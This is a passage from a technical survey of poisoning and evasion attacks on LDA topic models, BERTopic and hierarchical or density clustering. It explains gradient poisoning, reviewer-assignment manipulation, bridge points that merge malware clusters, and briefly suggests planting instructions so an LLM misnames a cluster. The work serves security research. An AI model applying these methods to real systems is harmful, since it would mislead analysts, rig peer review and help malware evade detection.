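Adding "tariff" to a speech raises the count of "tariff" in the public finance topic by the share of "tariff" in that speech that LDA already assigns to public finance. The victim's program computes these shares anyway, so an attacker who runs the same program gets them without extra computation. A similar result holds without approximation when Mei and Zhu attack a support vector machine, a standard kind of classifier, because the matrix that needs inverting is the identity matrix, which is its own inverse.

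The approximation leaves out feedback. A higher count of "tariff" in public finance makes LDA credit more of the word's other occurrences to that topic, even in speeches the attacker never touched. It also raises the weight of public finance in the altered speech, which pulls that speech's other words towards the topic. Both effects usually help the attacker, so the approximation should tend to understate the effect of a well-placed word. For small changes to a large corpus, the shares move little and the error is modest, but it can become serious when the attacker heavily alters a short document.

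The last step is to get from counts to the risk. Write $e_{kv} = \hat\beta_{kv} - \beta^*_{kv}$ for the amount by which a word is too probable. With squared distance, the approximate gradient is

$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial m_{dv}} \approx \sum_{k} \frac{\phi_{dvk}}{\Lambda_k}\left(e_{kv} - \sum_{u}\hat\beta_{ku}\,e_{ku}\right),$$

where $u$ runs over the vocabulary. The sum inside the brackets appears because any word added to a topic dilutes all the others, and it is usually small. When "tariff" falls short of its target, $e_{kv}$ is negative, and adding the word lowers the risk.

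### Which documents are worth changing

The effect of an added word is proportional to $\phi_{dvk}$, so an attacker who can add only a fixed number of words has the most effect by putting them in documents where LDA will assign them to the intended topic. These are mostly documents already devoted to that topic.

Suppose a model has just two topics of equal size, public finance and foreign policy, and "tariff" has a credited count of 20 in public finance and 80 in foreign policy. In a speech with 90 words on public finance and 10 on foreign policy, the share of "tariff" that goes to public finance is about $90 \times 20 / (90 \times 20 + 10 \times 80) \approx 0.7$. In a speech that splits its words evenly, it is about 0.2. An extra "tariff" therefore adds more than three times as much to the word's link with public finance in the first speech as in the second. In the second, it mostly strengthens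 the link with foreign policy, which the attacker doesn't want.

The same reasoning applies to removing words. Deleting one occurrence of a word lowers the topic's count by one if LDA credits the word entirely to that topic in the document, but by only 0.2 if the topic's share is 0.2. The attacker can delete only the occurrences a document contains, while additions have no such limit. The division by $\Lambda_k$ also makes small topics easier targets. An added word changes a topic with 1,000 credited words ten times as much as one with 10,000.

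A forgettable speech that sticks to taxes and budgets is a better place for the planted word than a famous one that ranges widely, so the attacker doesn't need to pick the topic's most important or most widely read documents. Once the best speeches reach the limit on planted words per document, the attacker has to use speeches with a lower share of the topic, where each extra word has less effect.

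An attacker who can only submit new documents also has to establish each document's topic. If a new text contained only "tariff", LDA would assign it a topic based on that word alone, and in the example that topic would be foreign policy. To link "tariff" to public finance instead, the attacker has to surround it with "tax", "budget" and other words typical of that topic, which also count against the attack budget.

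### From the gradient to an altered corpus

The gradient is only valid near the current corpus, because the shares drift as the counts change. Mei and Zhu therefore take many small steps, and the attacker recomputes the shares after each one:

1. Fit LDA to the current corpus and record the topics and shares.
2. Compute the approximate gradient for every count.
3. Move all the counts a short distance in the direction that lowers the risk.
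4. Project the result back inside the limits, which means replacing it with the nearest matrix that has no negative counts and respects both the total and the per-document budget.

The attacker repeats these steps until the risk stops falling. Iteration $t$ is $M^{(t+1)} = \mathrm{Proj}\big(M^{(t)} - s_t \nabla R\big)$, where $s_t$ is the step length. In the supervised experiments, Mei and Zhu used step lengths that shrink with each iteration, such as $1/t$. Refitting the model takes most of the computing time.

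During the optimisation, word counts are fractions. A speech may contain "tariff" 2.4 times, and LDA can handle this because its updates only multiply counts by shares. A real speech needs whole-number counts, so the attacker rounds them at the end. This can undo an attack that spreads its changes too thinly. If the optimiser has added 0.4 occurrences to each of 885 speeches, a total of 354, rounding to the nearest whole number removes them all. Counts that round up can also push the attack over its budget. It makes sense for the attacker to refit LDA to the rounded corpus before submitting it and check that the word is still where the attacker wanted it.

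The value of an optimised attack depends on how much an attacker could achieve by common sense. Mei and Zhu compared the two approaches on supervised learners. They first tried to make a support vector machine that rates wines rely almost entirely on alcohol content. Moving each data point to the nearest position that fitted the target took an effort of 515, on a scale based on squared changes to the data, and the optimised attack took 370. They also tried to make a spam filter ignore the word "credit". Deleting the word from the data took 390, and the optimised attack took 232. The savings were moderate, and both learners are simpler than LDA.

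### How many words does it take?

The approximation makes it possible to estimate the cost of planting a word on the back of an envelope. Take an illustrative topic with 43,840 tokens, where a token is one occurrence of a word, and suppose that its tenth most probable word has a probability of 0.8%. The attacker wants to give the same probability to a word that the topic doesn't yet contain. If LDA credits every added token to the topic, the number needed, $x$, satisfies

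$$\frac{x}{43{,}840 + x} = 0.008, \qquad\text{so}\qquad x = \frac{0.008 \times 43{,}840}{0.992} \approx 354.$$

The added tokens also increase the denominator, because they make the topic larger. This lowers the share of the old tenth word, so the new word matches it slightly earlier, when both have about 351 tokens.

If LDA assigns only half of each added token to the topic, the attacker needs about 707 tokens to reach 0.8%. The other half, equivalent to about 354 tokens, goes to other topics. If it all goes to one topic of similar size and shape, the planted word would also reach tenth place there, and an analyst who sees the same odd word in two lists has more reason to be suspicious.

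With a limit of five added words per document, the attacker would need 71 documents to add 354 tokens and 142 to add 707. Some corpora may not contain 71 documents that are almost entirely about the topic. In that case, the average share falls and the attacker needs more tokens. The number of tokens also scales with the size of the topic, so in a corpus ten times as large with the same proportions, the attacker would need ten times as many, though still the same fraction of the text.

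The number of tokens an attacker needs also depends on how the analyst ranks a topic's words. Blei and Lafferty prefer a score that multiplies a word's probability in the topic by the logarithm of the ratio between that probability and the word's geometric mean probability across all topics. A word that is equally probable in every topic scores zero, however common it is. Under this score, a planted word that appears in only one topic could rank above more common words and might need far fewer than 354 tokens. A planted word that LDA splits between two topics would lose some of this advantage.

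### Poisoning as teaching

Mei and Zhu's formulation belongs to a field called machine teaching, which reverses the usual problem of machine learning by starting with a model and looking for data that will lead a learner to it. Zhu (2015), in *Machine Teaching*, describes a teacher, Tina, who knows what she wants her student Steve to learn and how he learns, and who looks for the best training set to give him. An attacker who wants a topic model to include "tariff" in its public finance topic is in Tina's position, with the topic model as the student.

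A learner can need far fewer examples when they are well chosen than when they are random. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (2018) illustrates this with a learner that must find a threshold between 0 and 1, below which the answer is "no" and above which it is "yes". To find the threshold to within 0.001, the learner needs on the order of 1,000 random examples. If it can choose its own questions, it needs about ten, because each answer halves the remaining interval. A teacher who already knows the threshold needs to provide only two examples, one just below and one just above.

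The overview also gives an example without labels, in which a learner fits a bell curve to points by computing their mean and variance. In one dimension, two points are enough to teach any such curve. For example, the teacher can supply −1 and 1 to teach a mean of 0 and a variance of 2. In $d$ dimensions, it takes $d + 1$ points. A poisoner usually has a harder job than these teachers, because most of the training data are already in place and pull the learner towards the clean result. But the examples show why the effect of random noise is a poor guide to the effect of a small amount of chosen data.

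The teaching view also distinguishes two versions of the attacker's problem. An attacker can fix the poisoning budget and get as close to the target as possible, or fix an acceptable distance from the target and poison as little as possible. Mei and Zhu's question, how an attacker can "minimally poison the corpus", sounds like the second version, but the limits in the bilevel problem fix the budget, as in the first. To solve the second version, the attacker can solve the first for several budgets and keep the smallest one that gets close enough to the target.

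### What the attacker has to know

The teacher needs to know how the learner works. The overview gives the example of teaching a line through the origin to ridge regression, which shrinks its estimate towards zero. One training point is enough, but the teacher must place it just far enough off the true line to cancel the shrinkage. If the teacher doesn't know how strongly the learner shrinks its estimate, no finite training set can teach the exact line. LDA has comparable settings in $\alpha$ and $\eta$, and an attacker who guesses them wrongly will compute the wrong shares. However, the attacker doesn't need exact probabilities to plant a word in a topic's top-ten list.

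In their paper on supervised learners, Mei and Zhu call full knowledge of the learning algorithm "a strong assumption" and justify it as a starting point. For LDA the attacker also needs the corpus, because a document's topic shares depend on all the other documents. That is realistic for parliamentary speeches, which anyone can download, but much less so for a company's customer emails. The analyst's choice of vocabulary before fitting the model can also matter. For the *Science* articles, Blei and Lafferty kept 10,000 terms and dropped the rest. If an analyst's filter drops the planted word, it can't appear in any topic, however many times the attacker added it.

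The attacker also has to assume a number of topics, because the target is a table with one row per topic. Blei and Lafferty's algorithm likewise takes the number as given. If the attacker plans for 50 topics and the analyst chooses 60, public finance may split in two, with "tariff" in either part or in a new topic on trade. An attacker unsure about the victim's settings could borrow from work on teaching whole classes, where one training set has to serve many students. The overview describes optimising the training set for either the worst-off student or the average one. A poisoner would do this by fitting LDA with several numbers of topics at every step, which would take several times the computation.

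Even for an attacker with full knowledge, Mei and Zhu claim a solution only "up to local optima". One reason is that the victim's model may differ from the one the attacker planned for. Blei and Lafferty's fitting procedure finds a local optimum that depends on the starting topics, and they suggest restarting it several times to find a good one. The attacker computes shares from one fit, but the victim may reach another in which public finance looks different. The attacker's search also starts from the clean corpus and follows the gradient, so it can stop at an attack that no small change improves, even though a very different set of edits would work better. For some other NP-hard poisoning problems, Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Some Submodular Data-Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learners*, use greedy algorithms with theoretical guarantees on the quality of the result. The gradient method for LDA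 has no comparable guarantee, so when it fails to plant a word within a budget, a better attack may still exist.

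## How well have attacks on topic models worked?

The evidence that LDA can be poisoned comes mainly from the paper that proposed the attack. Mei and Zhu tested their gradient method on debates in the US House of Representatives, New Year wishes, and Associated Press newswire articles. They fitted 10 to 15 topics, used five runs, and compared their attack with a baseline that inserted words at random.

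### Planting one word and removing another

One attack put "marijuana" among the ten most probable words of a topic about legislation by adding about 350 tokens, or 0.08% of the corpus, across 320 documents. Nearly all of those documents gained only one word.

These figures imply a corpus of roughly 440,000 tokens. If the legislation topic held a tenth of them, it was about as large as the illustrative topic in which a new word needed 354 tokens. The experiment therefore used about as many tokens as simple counting predicts, assuming LDA assigned nearly all of them to the right topic. The match is rough because the topic's size and the probability of its tenth word may have differed from those in the illustration.

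Random insertion is an easy baseline to beat because it wastes tokens on documents about other subjects. A harder baseline would be a person who adds the word by hand to documents that are plainly about legislation. The optimised attack might save only a moderate amount of effort over that baseline, as Mei and Zhu's attacks on supervised learners did.

Another attack pushed "Iraq" out of the top ten words in a topic about war. Deleting about 170 occurrences of the word moved it to twelfth place, so an analyst who printed fifteen words per topic, as Blei and colleagues did for their "Education" topic, would still have seen it.

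An analyst may wonder why "marijuana" is in a list, but she will notice that "Iraq" is missing only if she expected to find it. But an attacker needs access to existing documents to delete words from them. Someone who can only contribute new documents would have to push "Iraq" off the list by adding other war words until enough of them outranked it. Deletion has also received little attention in research on language models, where *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) found that almost all of the literature deals with inserting or substituting content.

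Mei and Zhu also ran an attack on the word pair "debt" and "ceiling". People read a topic's words together, so these two suggest a political dispute that neither suggests alone. Under the approximate gradient, the attack must change separate tokens for each word, so changing the ranks of two words should take about twice as many token changes as changing one.

### Making the altered documents readable

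LDA ignores word order, so an attack planned in word counts can produce ungrammatical documents. Mei and Zhu tried two attacks that use more linguistic structure, one based on parts of speech and the other on whole sentences. It is unclear which corpus the sentence attack used, because a table in the paper lists it under the House debates but the text describes it on the New Year wishes. The corpus matters because a wish is short, so one extra sentence can make up much of it, which makes the attack's approximation less reliable.

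Adding a whole sentence also adds words the attacker didn't want. Eisenhofer, Quiring and colleagues (2023) addressed this problem in *No more Reviewer #2*, where they altered computer security papers to influence which reviewers a conference's software would choose. The software used LDA to compare each submission with the reviewers' publications. Their attack searches for a useful change in word counts, writes it into the paper, then recounts the words and searches again from the new counts. Repeating this cycle raised the success rate in one setting from 77% to 100%.

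The attacks succeeded less often when the documents had to stay readable. With a modest number of visible changes, such as synonyms, spelling mistakes, extra references and generated text, about 41% of the attacks succeeded. Allowing hidden changes to the file format as well brought the rate close to 100%. A poisoner who needs only one extra word per document has an easier job, but Mei and Zhu did not ask people to read the altered documents or topics, so we can't tell from their results how often an analyst would become suspicious.

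Eisenhofer and colleagues tested whether people could spot their manipulated papers. They gave each participant, a security researcher, either an original or a manipulated paper, asked for a short review, and only then asked whether someone had tampered with the paper. They report that the manipulated papers were often indistinguishable from genuine ones. Each participant read a single paper closely, whereas a topic model's user usually reads very few of the documents, so users may be even less likely to notice words planted in a corpus.

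### Does the attack work on a model the attacker hasn't seen?

Mei and Zhu planned their attacks against variational inference, but found that they also transferred to Gibbs sampling, which many programs use to fit LDA. Gibbs sampling gives every token a random topic, then goes through the corpus many times, drawing a new topic for each token. The probability of drawing a topic is proportional to the topic's share of the document multiplied by the word's share of the topic.

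That result is plausible, since both methods build topics by counting how often each word is assigned to each topic. Variational inference divides a planted token among several topics, while Gibbs sampling assigns the whole token to one topic at a time, but the totals over 350 tokens should be similar. The test changed only the fitting method, however, and the attacker still knew the corpus and the number of topics.

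Eisenhofer and colleagues found transfer much harder, even between models fitted by the same method. LDA's random start changes the fitted model so much that a paper altered to mislead one model will probably fail against another trained on the same data. They therefore fitted eight substitute models and kept altering the paper until it misled all of them. About 80% of these attacks succeeded against a system the researchers had no access to.

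Using eight substitute models instead of one made the attack far more conspicuous. The median number of changed words rose from 1,990 to 7,556, almost as many as an average submission contains. Changes on that scale are practical only if they can be hidden in the file.

The two findings are compatible. Eisenhofer and colleagues altered one document and needed a particular reviewer to rank highly, which depends on that document's whole topic mixture under a model they hadn't seen. Mei and Zhu altered the corpus itself, so every model fitted to it learns from the planted words, and they needed only one word to reach the top of a list. A poisoner could still use several models, as Eisenhofer and colleagues did. If that increased the number of tokens needed by the same factor of nearly four, planting "marijuana" would take about 1,300 tokens, or 0.3% of the corpus. This is only an extrapolation,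 but the attack would still be small.

Eisenhofer and colleagues found that knowing the exact training data made surprisingly little difference to their attacks. The attacks succeeded 78% of the time when the substitute corpus was identical to the real one and 83% when the two had no papers in common. Both corpora contained papers by the same reviewers, which the attacker could collect from public sources. This makes Mei and Zhu's assumption of full knowledge look less restrictive, at least for public text. However, a poisoner has to choose which documents in the real corpus to change, and a substitute can't supply those.

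### What would change in a larger corpus?

Mei and Zhu used small corpora with few topics. A larger corpus requires more planted tokens, but dividing it into more topics reduces the number, because each topic is smaller. Zhou and colleagues, whose EvaLDA attack alters documents after training, fitted 120 topics to 9.7 million words of machine learning papers, so an average topic would have about 81,000 tokens. By the same calculation as before, giving a planted word a probability of 0.8% in that topic would take about 650 tokens, or 0.007% of the corpus. That is less than a tenth of the share in the "marijuana" experiment, in a corpus 22 times as large.

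An attacker who can't edit existing documents would have to add more text. If each of 350 new documents contained "marijuana" once among 20 ordinary words about legislation, they would add 7,350 tokens to the corpus in the experiment, or about 1.7%. The extra legislation words would also enlarge the topic and so dilute the planted word. Putting several copies of the word in each document would require less added text but make the repetition easier to see.

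Zhou and colleagues argue that poisoning is harder in practice than evasion because it requires edit access to the entire training corpus. That overstates the access needed to carry out the "marijuana" attack, which altered only 320 documents, but planning an attack does require knowledge of the whole corpus.

Success in these experiments also means only that a topic's top ten words changed. A word in tenth place may account for less than 1% of a topic, so planting it can mislead someone who reads the list and still leave the documents' topic mixtures almost unchanged. If a program uses those mixtures to recommend articles or assign reviewers, a change in the top ten words doesn't show that its decisions would change.

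### Altering one document after training

Zhou and colleagues ran EvaLDA against models fitted by Gibbs sampling, with full access to the model. Running the sampler for every possible replacement would take too long, so they estimate the weight of topic $k$ in a document of $N$ words as

$$\theta_k^{t} = \frac{1}{K}\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_v n_v\,\varphi_{kv}\right)^{t},$$

where $K$ is the number of topics, $n_v$ is how often word $v$ occurs in the document, $\varphi_{kv}$ is its probability in the topic, and $t$ is the number of sampling rounds being imitated. Replacing one occurrence of $w$ with $w'$ changes the sum by $\varphi_{kw'} - \varphi_{kw}$. The attack therefore looks for words that are rare in the target topic and have close neighbours that are common in it. It scores each replacement separately and makes the best ones until it reaches the limit. Since the size of that difference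 determines the order of the replacements for any $t$, it makes sense that the results hardly depended on $t$.

The researchers tested 50 documents from each of two collections. The machine learning papers averaged 3,211 words, so the 1% limit allowed about 32 word replacements. The average gain was 2.6 places. Associated Press articles averaged only 192 words, so the researchers raised the limit to 2%, or about four words. The topic started in sixth place and gained 0.9 places.

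The choice of replacement words made a large difference. True synonyms moved a topic in the machine learning papers by only about half a place. The larger gains came from replacements that were close to the original words in a word embedding, which represents each word as a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it. Words that are close in an embedding can have quite different meanings. In a 111-word news report about a murder trial, the attack changed "testimony" to "conviction" and "judge" to "prosecutor". This moved the chosen topic from tenth place to fourth and raised its share from 2% to 13%, but it also made the report false, because it now called the judge a prosecutor.

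The percentages in the table below measure the change as a share of the whole corpus for poisoning attacks and as a share of one document for evasion attacks.

| Attack | Type | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mei and Zhu: add "marijuana" | Poisoning | About 350 tokens, 0.08% of the corpus | Top ten of the legislation topic |
| Mei and Zhu: delete "Iraq" | Poisoning | About 170 tokens | Twelfth in the war topic |
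| Zhou and colleagues: machine learning papers | Evasion | 1% of a document, about 32 words | Topic gains 2.6 places |
| Zhou and colleagues: news articles | Evasion | 2% of a document, about 4 words | Topic gains 0.9 places |
| Eisenhofer and colleagues: select a reviewer, full access | Evasion | About 700 words, 9% of a paper | Nearly always succeeds |
| Eisenhofer and colleagues: reject a reviewer, full access | Evasion | About 1,030 words, 13% of a paper | Nearly always succeeds |

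Eisenhofer and colleagues conclude that LDA is fairly robust compared with neural networks, which a change of a few words can fool. They also chose easy targets, reviewers who already ranked among the ten best matches for the paper.

### Neural topic models, BERTopic and language models

Many analysts now use newer methods than LDA. Searches of arXiv found no poisoning studies of neural topic models, BERTopic (which clusters documents by meaning), or topic discovery by large language models, though work published elsewhere may exist. The nearest case is an attack on a working system that clusters people's chats with an AI model. Any claim about how far the LDA results apply to the newer methods is therefore an inference from how those methods work.

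*Risk and Response in Large Language Models* (2024) shows a typical use of BERTopic, sorting 38,961 conversations in which people tried to make an AI model misbehave. A network trained beforehand turned each conversation into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings had similar embeddings. A program called UMAP reduced each embedding to five numbers. HDBSCAN, a relative of DBSCAN, looked for dense groups of at least 150 conversations.

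Only after this does BERTopic choose the words that describe each cluster. Its standard score for word $v$ in cluster $k$ is

$$W_{vk} = n_{vk}\,\log\left(1 + \frac{A}{n_v}\right),$$

where $n_{vk}$ is the word's count in the cluster, $n_v$ is its count in the whole corpus and $A$ is the average number of words per cluster. The score favours words that are common in one cluster and rare elsewhere.

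Planting a word in this list could be easier than planting it in an LDA topic. Each document belongs to at most one cluster, so every added token counts fully towards that cluster, and the attacker doesn't have to work out how a document's words are divided among topics. A word also scores higher if it occurs nowhere else. For example, in a corpus of ten clusters with 44,000 words each, the tenth word in one cluster's list might occur 350 times in that cluster and 3,500 times overall. A planted word found only in that cluster would match its score with about 163 occurrences.

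The attack depends on the altered documents staying in their cluster, and some evidence suggests they would. *Ranking Manipulation for Conversational Search Engines* (2024) measured how much embeddings changed when an attacker inserted text into documents to manipulate a search engine. The median similarity between an original document and its altered version was 0.93, compared with 0.47 for two arbitrary documents. A single extra word should usually change the embedding even less, though a document at the edge of a cluster could still move to another one.

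The analyst's settings could stop such an attack by accident. *Risk and Response in Large Language Models* set the word counter to ignore any word found in fewer than 10% of texts, and BERTopic treats each cluster as one text when counting words. With more than ten clusters, a word planted in only one of them would be ignored. The study also used an option that favours words close in meaning to the cluster's documents, so a planted "marijuana" would be less likely than "tariff" to become a keyword for a cluster about taxes.

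Mei and Zhu's gradient is little help to an attacker who wants to change BERTopic's clusters. In LDA, adding a word shifts a document's topic shares slightly, whereas in BERTopic most small edits leave the document in the same cluster, and a slightly larger edit can move it to another. Without a gradual change to follow, the attacker has to consider where documents lie in the embedding space, as with other attacks on clustering.

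An attacker could submit enough similar documents to form a new cluster. With the settings above, that would take at least 150 documents, or about 0.4% of the collection. *GuardRAG* (2026) offers indirect evidence that planted documents tend to cluster together. It examined systems that fetch documents to help a language model answer a question. In 862 of 900 cases, a clustering algorithm put all the fetched planted documents into one cluster. Those documents were all meant to influence the answer to the same question, so some similarity is to be expected. Planted documents on a single theme would probably be similar too, but UMAP and HDBSCAN might still split them up or group them with genuine ones.

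An attacker can also rewrite a document so that its meaning changes. *Vulnerability of Text-Matching in ML/AI Conference Reviewer Assignments to Collusions* (2024) describes how an author and a reviewer can work together to get the reviewer assigned to the author's paper. A language model rewrites the abstract to include themes from the reviewer's publications, and the reviewer selects which publications the system will see. In one example, this moved the reviewer from 101st to first in similarity to the paper. The system compared texts without clustering them, but the example shows that changing a document's themes can have effects that adding a stray word would not.

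Neural topic models pose a different difficulty because they learn topics by training a network, so an added word changes many connected parameters instead of just increasing a count. The optimality conditions still exist in principle, but the shortcut of holding LDA's shares fixed has no direct equivalent. Models that learn their own word embeddings from the corpus may be open to another kind of attack, since *Humpty Dumpty* (2020) showed that changes to a corpus can move words in embeddings trained on it.

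When a language model reads the documents and names the topics, adding a word to hundreds of documents may achieve little, because the model can treat it as irrelevant. Inserting instructions about what to call the topic might work better. In a system that first clusters the documents by their embeddings, the small effect of inserted text on an embedding would help the attacker. The altered document would probably stay in its cluster, and the model could read the instructions when it names that cluster.

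## How can a few added points merge or split clusters?

Single linkage, DBSCAN and HDBSCAN (which BERTopic uses to group documents) join points through chains of neighbours. Two distant points share a cluster if a chain of closely spaced points connects them, so an attacker can merge two clusters by adding points in the gap between them.

### Closing a gap

If an analyst cuts the single-linkage dendrogram for the earlier points (0, 1, 2, 10, 11 and 12) at a distance of 3, the gap of 8 between 2 and 10 separates them into two clusters. One point added at 6 leaves two gaps of 4, so it forms its own cluster and the original two don't change. Two points added at about 4.67 and 7.33 leave three gaps of about 2.67, which are below the cutoff, so all the points merge into one cluster.

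To close a gap of length $g$ when the cut is at height $h$, an attacker needs $\lceil g/h \rceil - 1$ points, where the brackets mean rounding up. This number doesn't depend on the size of the clusters, so if two points are enough to merge clusters of three members, two are also enough to merge clusters of 3,000 across the same gap.

An analyst could undo this merger by lowering the cut to 2, which would restore the two original groups and leave the added points on their own. To prevent that, the attacker has to space the bridge points as closely as the points inside the clusters. With seven added points at 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, every point is 1 away from its neighbours. Any cut at 1 or higher then puts everything in one cluster, and any lower cut puts every point in its own cluster.

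By the distance between clusterings, merging the six original points changes 18 entries of the co-membership matrix and separating them all changes 12. A rule that picks the cut closest to the clean result would therefore split both clusters into single points, even though the attacker added the bridge to merge them.

The same thing happens with larger clusters. Merging two clusters of $a$ points each changes $2a^2$ entries, while breaking both up completely changes only $2a^2 - 2a$. Real clusters also have some loosely attached members, so the lower cut does harm if the bridge is tighter than those loose links.

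### Searching for the best bridge

When the analyst cuts the dendrogram into $k$ clusters, the cut severs $k - 1$ links. Each link would have joined two branches at their closest pair of points. Biggio and colleagues use the midpoint of each pair as a candidate, so the attacker has $k - 1$ points to try and doesn't need to search the whole space. The attacker adds the best candidate, reads the new dendrogram and repeats until the budget runs out. This search is greedy because it picks the best next point without planning further ahead.

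The attacker can compare the candidates by adding each one in turn, rerunning the clustering and measuring the damage. This takes $k - 1$ runs for every point added. An attack on DBSCAN or HDBSCAN would take a similar amount of computation because, as *Sonic* points out, both algorithms must recompute the whole clustering when new data arrive.

A faster method avoids rerunning the clustering for each candidate point. It assumes that each point would merge the two clusters beside it and calculates the resulting damage. The attacker therefore favors points between large clusters, but some of those gaps may be too wide for one point to close.

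Testing every candidate has the opposite weakness, because it counts only the damage each point does immediately. In the six-point example with the cut at 3, the midpoint at 6 does no damage by itself. If the data also contained a small cluster that a single point could join to another, the attacker would choose that merger and might never start on the more damaging one. Biggio and colleagues therefore also tried a "soft" version, which gives each point a probability of belonging to each cluster, based on its distance from the cluster's members. The estimated damage then changes gradually, so the first point of a long bridge can raise the estimate before the bridge is complete.

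Midpoints can also waste part of the budget. On the six points, the search would add a point at 6, then points at 4 and 8, when two evenly spaced points are enough.

### Fragments instead of mergers

Biggio and colleagues tested these methods five times on each of three datasets. The attacker added 20 points to a toy set of 80 points in two banana-shaped bands, 25 points to 475 malware samples, and 10 images to 990 handwritten digits. The additions made up 20%, 5% and 1% of the resulting data, respectively. After each addition, the algorithm could choose a new cut, again the one closest to the clean clustering.

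The table gives the split and merge scores, where 1 means no damage of that kind.

| How the attacker chose each point | Toy data, 20%: split / merge | Malware, 5%: split / merge | Digits, 1%: split / merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 1.15 / 1.29 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Best of $k-1$ random points | 1.40 / 1.54 | 1.00 / 1.34 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Best bridge after rerunning the clustering | 2.40 / 1.40 | 1.49 / 1.31 | 33.9 / 1.02 |
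| Bridge with an assumed merger | 3.75 / 1.21 | 2.41 / 1.10 | 34.0 / 1.02 |
| Bridge with soft membership | 3.85 / 1.22 | 2.76 / 1.12 | 33.9 / 1.02 |

On the toy data, the number of clusters rose from 4 to between about 7 and 14, depending on the method. The bridges mostly split clusters, for the reason the seven-point bridge illustrates. The best of several random points caused more merging here than any bridge method, but less damage overall.

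On the malware data, purely random points had no effect because each one formed its own cluster. The soft method did best, probably because some of the gaps were too wide for a single point. The paper gives the starting number of clusters as about nine in the description of the experiment but as three in the results. Nine fits the final count of 20 to 25 better, since splitting nine clusters into 2.4 to 2.8 parts each would give about 22 to 25.

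The digits produced the most extreme scores with the smallest budget. Adding two images, 0.2% of the data, raised the number of clusters from 3 to 100, the most the experiment allowed. Each image has 784 pixels, so it is a point in 784 dimensions. A random point in that space lies far from everything else, but a midpoint between two real images doesn't. Suppose that the nearest 0 and 6 are 6 units apart, while many images lie 4 units from the closest image of the same digit. Adding the midpoint between that 0 and 6 connects the two digits through links of 3 units. Any cut low enough to separate the digits would then also detach all those images from their own clusters.

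A cluster can stay largely intact despite a split score of 34, because the score doesn't measure the size of the pieces. Single linkage often sheds outlying points one by one, so a cluster of 330 images could lose 33 of these points and keep the other 297 together. The limit of 100 clusters also capped the score, since three clusters can't each split into many more than 33 parts. An analyst would have seen far too many clusters, but the merge score of 1.02 shows that hardly any of them mixed different digits.

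### Hiding a group behind a few altered members

Bridging can also help an attacker hide samples in an existing cluster. In the obfuscation attack on the digits, the attacker disguised 3s as 6s. Biggio and colleagues gave the defender an advantage by choosing the cut that kept the result closest to the clustering of the unaltered images. As a result, when they allowed larger changes to the images, the 3s broke into two or three smaller clusters before joining the 6s.

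The attack altered all 100 images, but some of them eventually served as bridges for the rest. Biggio and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that a smarter attacker could alter only very few samples. If this works on malware, a malware author could hide a whole family by modifying a few of its members, and software that examined the other members individually would find no changes.

### Bridges made from working malware

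The points in these experiments were lists of numbers, and an attacker needs real files that produce those numbers. Biggio and colleagues took up this problem in 2014 with an attack on Malheur, an open-source tool that groups malware by its behaviour. Malheur uses records of what each program does in a sandbox, an isolated environment for running suspicious software. It represents a program as a list of ones and zeros that show which kinds of event occurred, then scales the list to length one. If two programs show $a$ and $b$ kinds of event and have $s$ in common, the distance between them is

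$$\sqrt{2 - \frac{2s}{\sqrt{ab}}}.$$

The attacker can't average two such programs, because an event either occurs or doesn't. Removing events might also stop the malware from working, and a harmless program might never enter the collection. Biggio and colleagues therefore copied one of the two programs at the ends of a gap and added events from the other until the copy was as close to equally distant from both as possible.

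For example, suppose two programs each show 10 kinds of event and share 8 of them, which puts them 0.63 apart. A third program that shows all 12 kinds of event found in the two lies 0.42 from each. If the clusters are cut at 0.49, the average height the researchers used for their older dataset, the first two programs start in separate clusters, and adding the third merges them.

That dataset held 3,131 malware samples collected up to August 2009. The researchers used half of it to find the cut that best recovered the known malware families, then attacked the clustering of the other half. The best bridge attack reduced 40 clusters to 5 when the added samples made up 2% of the data, and to a single cluster at 5%. Two per cent is about 32 samples, so each one removed about one cluster on average. The cut was set before the attack, which helps explain why these bridges merged clusters instead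 of fragmenting them, as happened in the 2013 experiments.

Random additions again had no effect. Knowing the true malware families gave an attacker little advantage here. Choosing each bridge to do the most harm to the recovery of those families worked about as well as simply maximising the change in the clustering.

A newer dataset of 657 samples from five families prominent in 2013 was harder to attack. The bridges couldn't merge all the clusters, and eventually adding more had no effect. Some of the combined programs were too far from both programs they were supposed to connect. Biggio and colleagues suspect that having fewer features (78 instead of 85) gave the attacker fewer ways to construct a bridge, though the difference is small.

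The attack on the newer data may still have done more damage than the researchers describe. The distance from the clean clustering reached 250, which they interpret as 250 changed pairs of samples, but their formula takes the square root of the number of changed matrix entries. If 250 is the value of that formula, 31,250 pairs changed, or about 58% of all pairs among the 329 samples.

Both tests assumed an attacker who knew the data and the height of the cut. An attacker who didn't know the height could guess low and build tighter bridges, but would need more samples. The researchers also switched off an option that speeds Malheur up by clustering a small set of representative samples. They expected this option to require a different attack, because it works somewhat like complete linkage.

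### Does complete linkage prevent bridging?

Complete linkage measures the distance between two clusters by the two members furthest apart, while single linkage uses the two nearest. For {0, 1, 2} and {10, 11, 12}, the complete-linkage distance is 12. A thin chain of points added between the clusters can merge them under single linkage, but it can't reduce that distance.

Added points can still split a cluster. Suppose the analyst uses complete linkage with a cut at 2.5, which gives the usual two clusters. An attacker adds one point at 2.6. This is now the nearest point to 2, so the algorithm joins 2 with 2.6 first, then 0 with 1. The distance between the two pairs is 2.6, just above the cut, so 0 and 1 end up in a different cluster from 2.

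*Poisoning Complete-Linkage Hierarchical Clustering* (Biggio, Bulò and colleagues, 2014) presents an attack designed specifically for complete linkage. It reports that the attack was effective on artificial data, malware and handwritten digits, the same kinds of data as in the single-linkage experiments. Switching from single to complete linkage therefore defeats an existing bridge attack, but an attacker can still design a new one.

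### Chains of Android apps

DBSCAN's fixed radius lets an attacker calculate in advance how many added points it takes to connect two clusters. Crussell and Kegelmeyer made this calculation for AnDarwin, which detects copied Android apps. They call the added apps "data mines".

AnDarwin represents an app as a set of features derived from its code. It compares two apps by their Jaccard similarity, which is the number of features they share divided by the number that at least one of them has. Two apps are neighbours if their similarity is at least a threshold, $T$. A chain uses the fewest apps when the similarity between consecutive apps is exactly $T$, because a higher similarity would require more apps and a lower one would break the chain.

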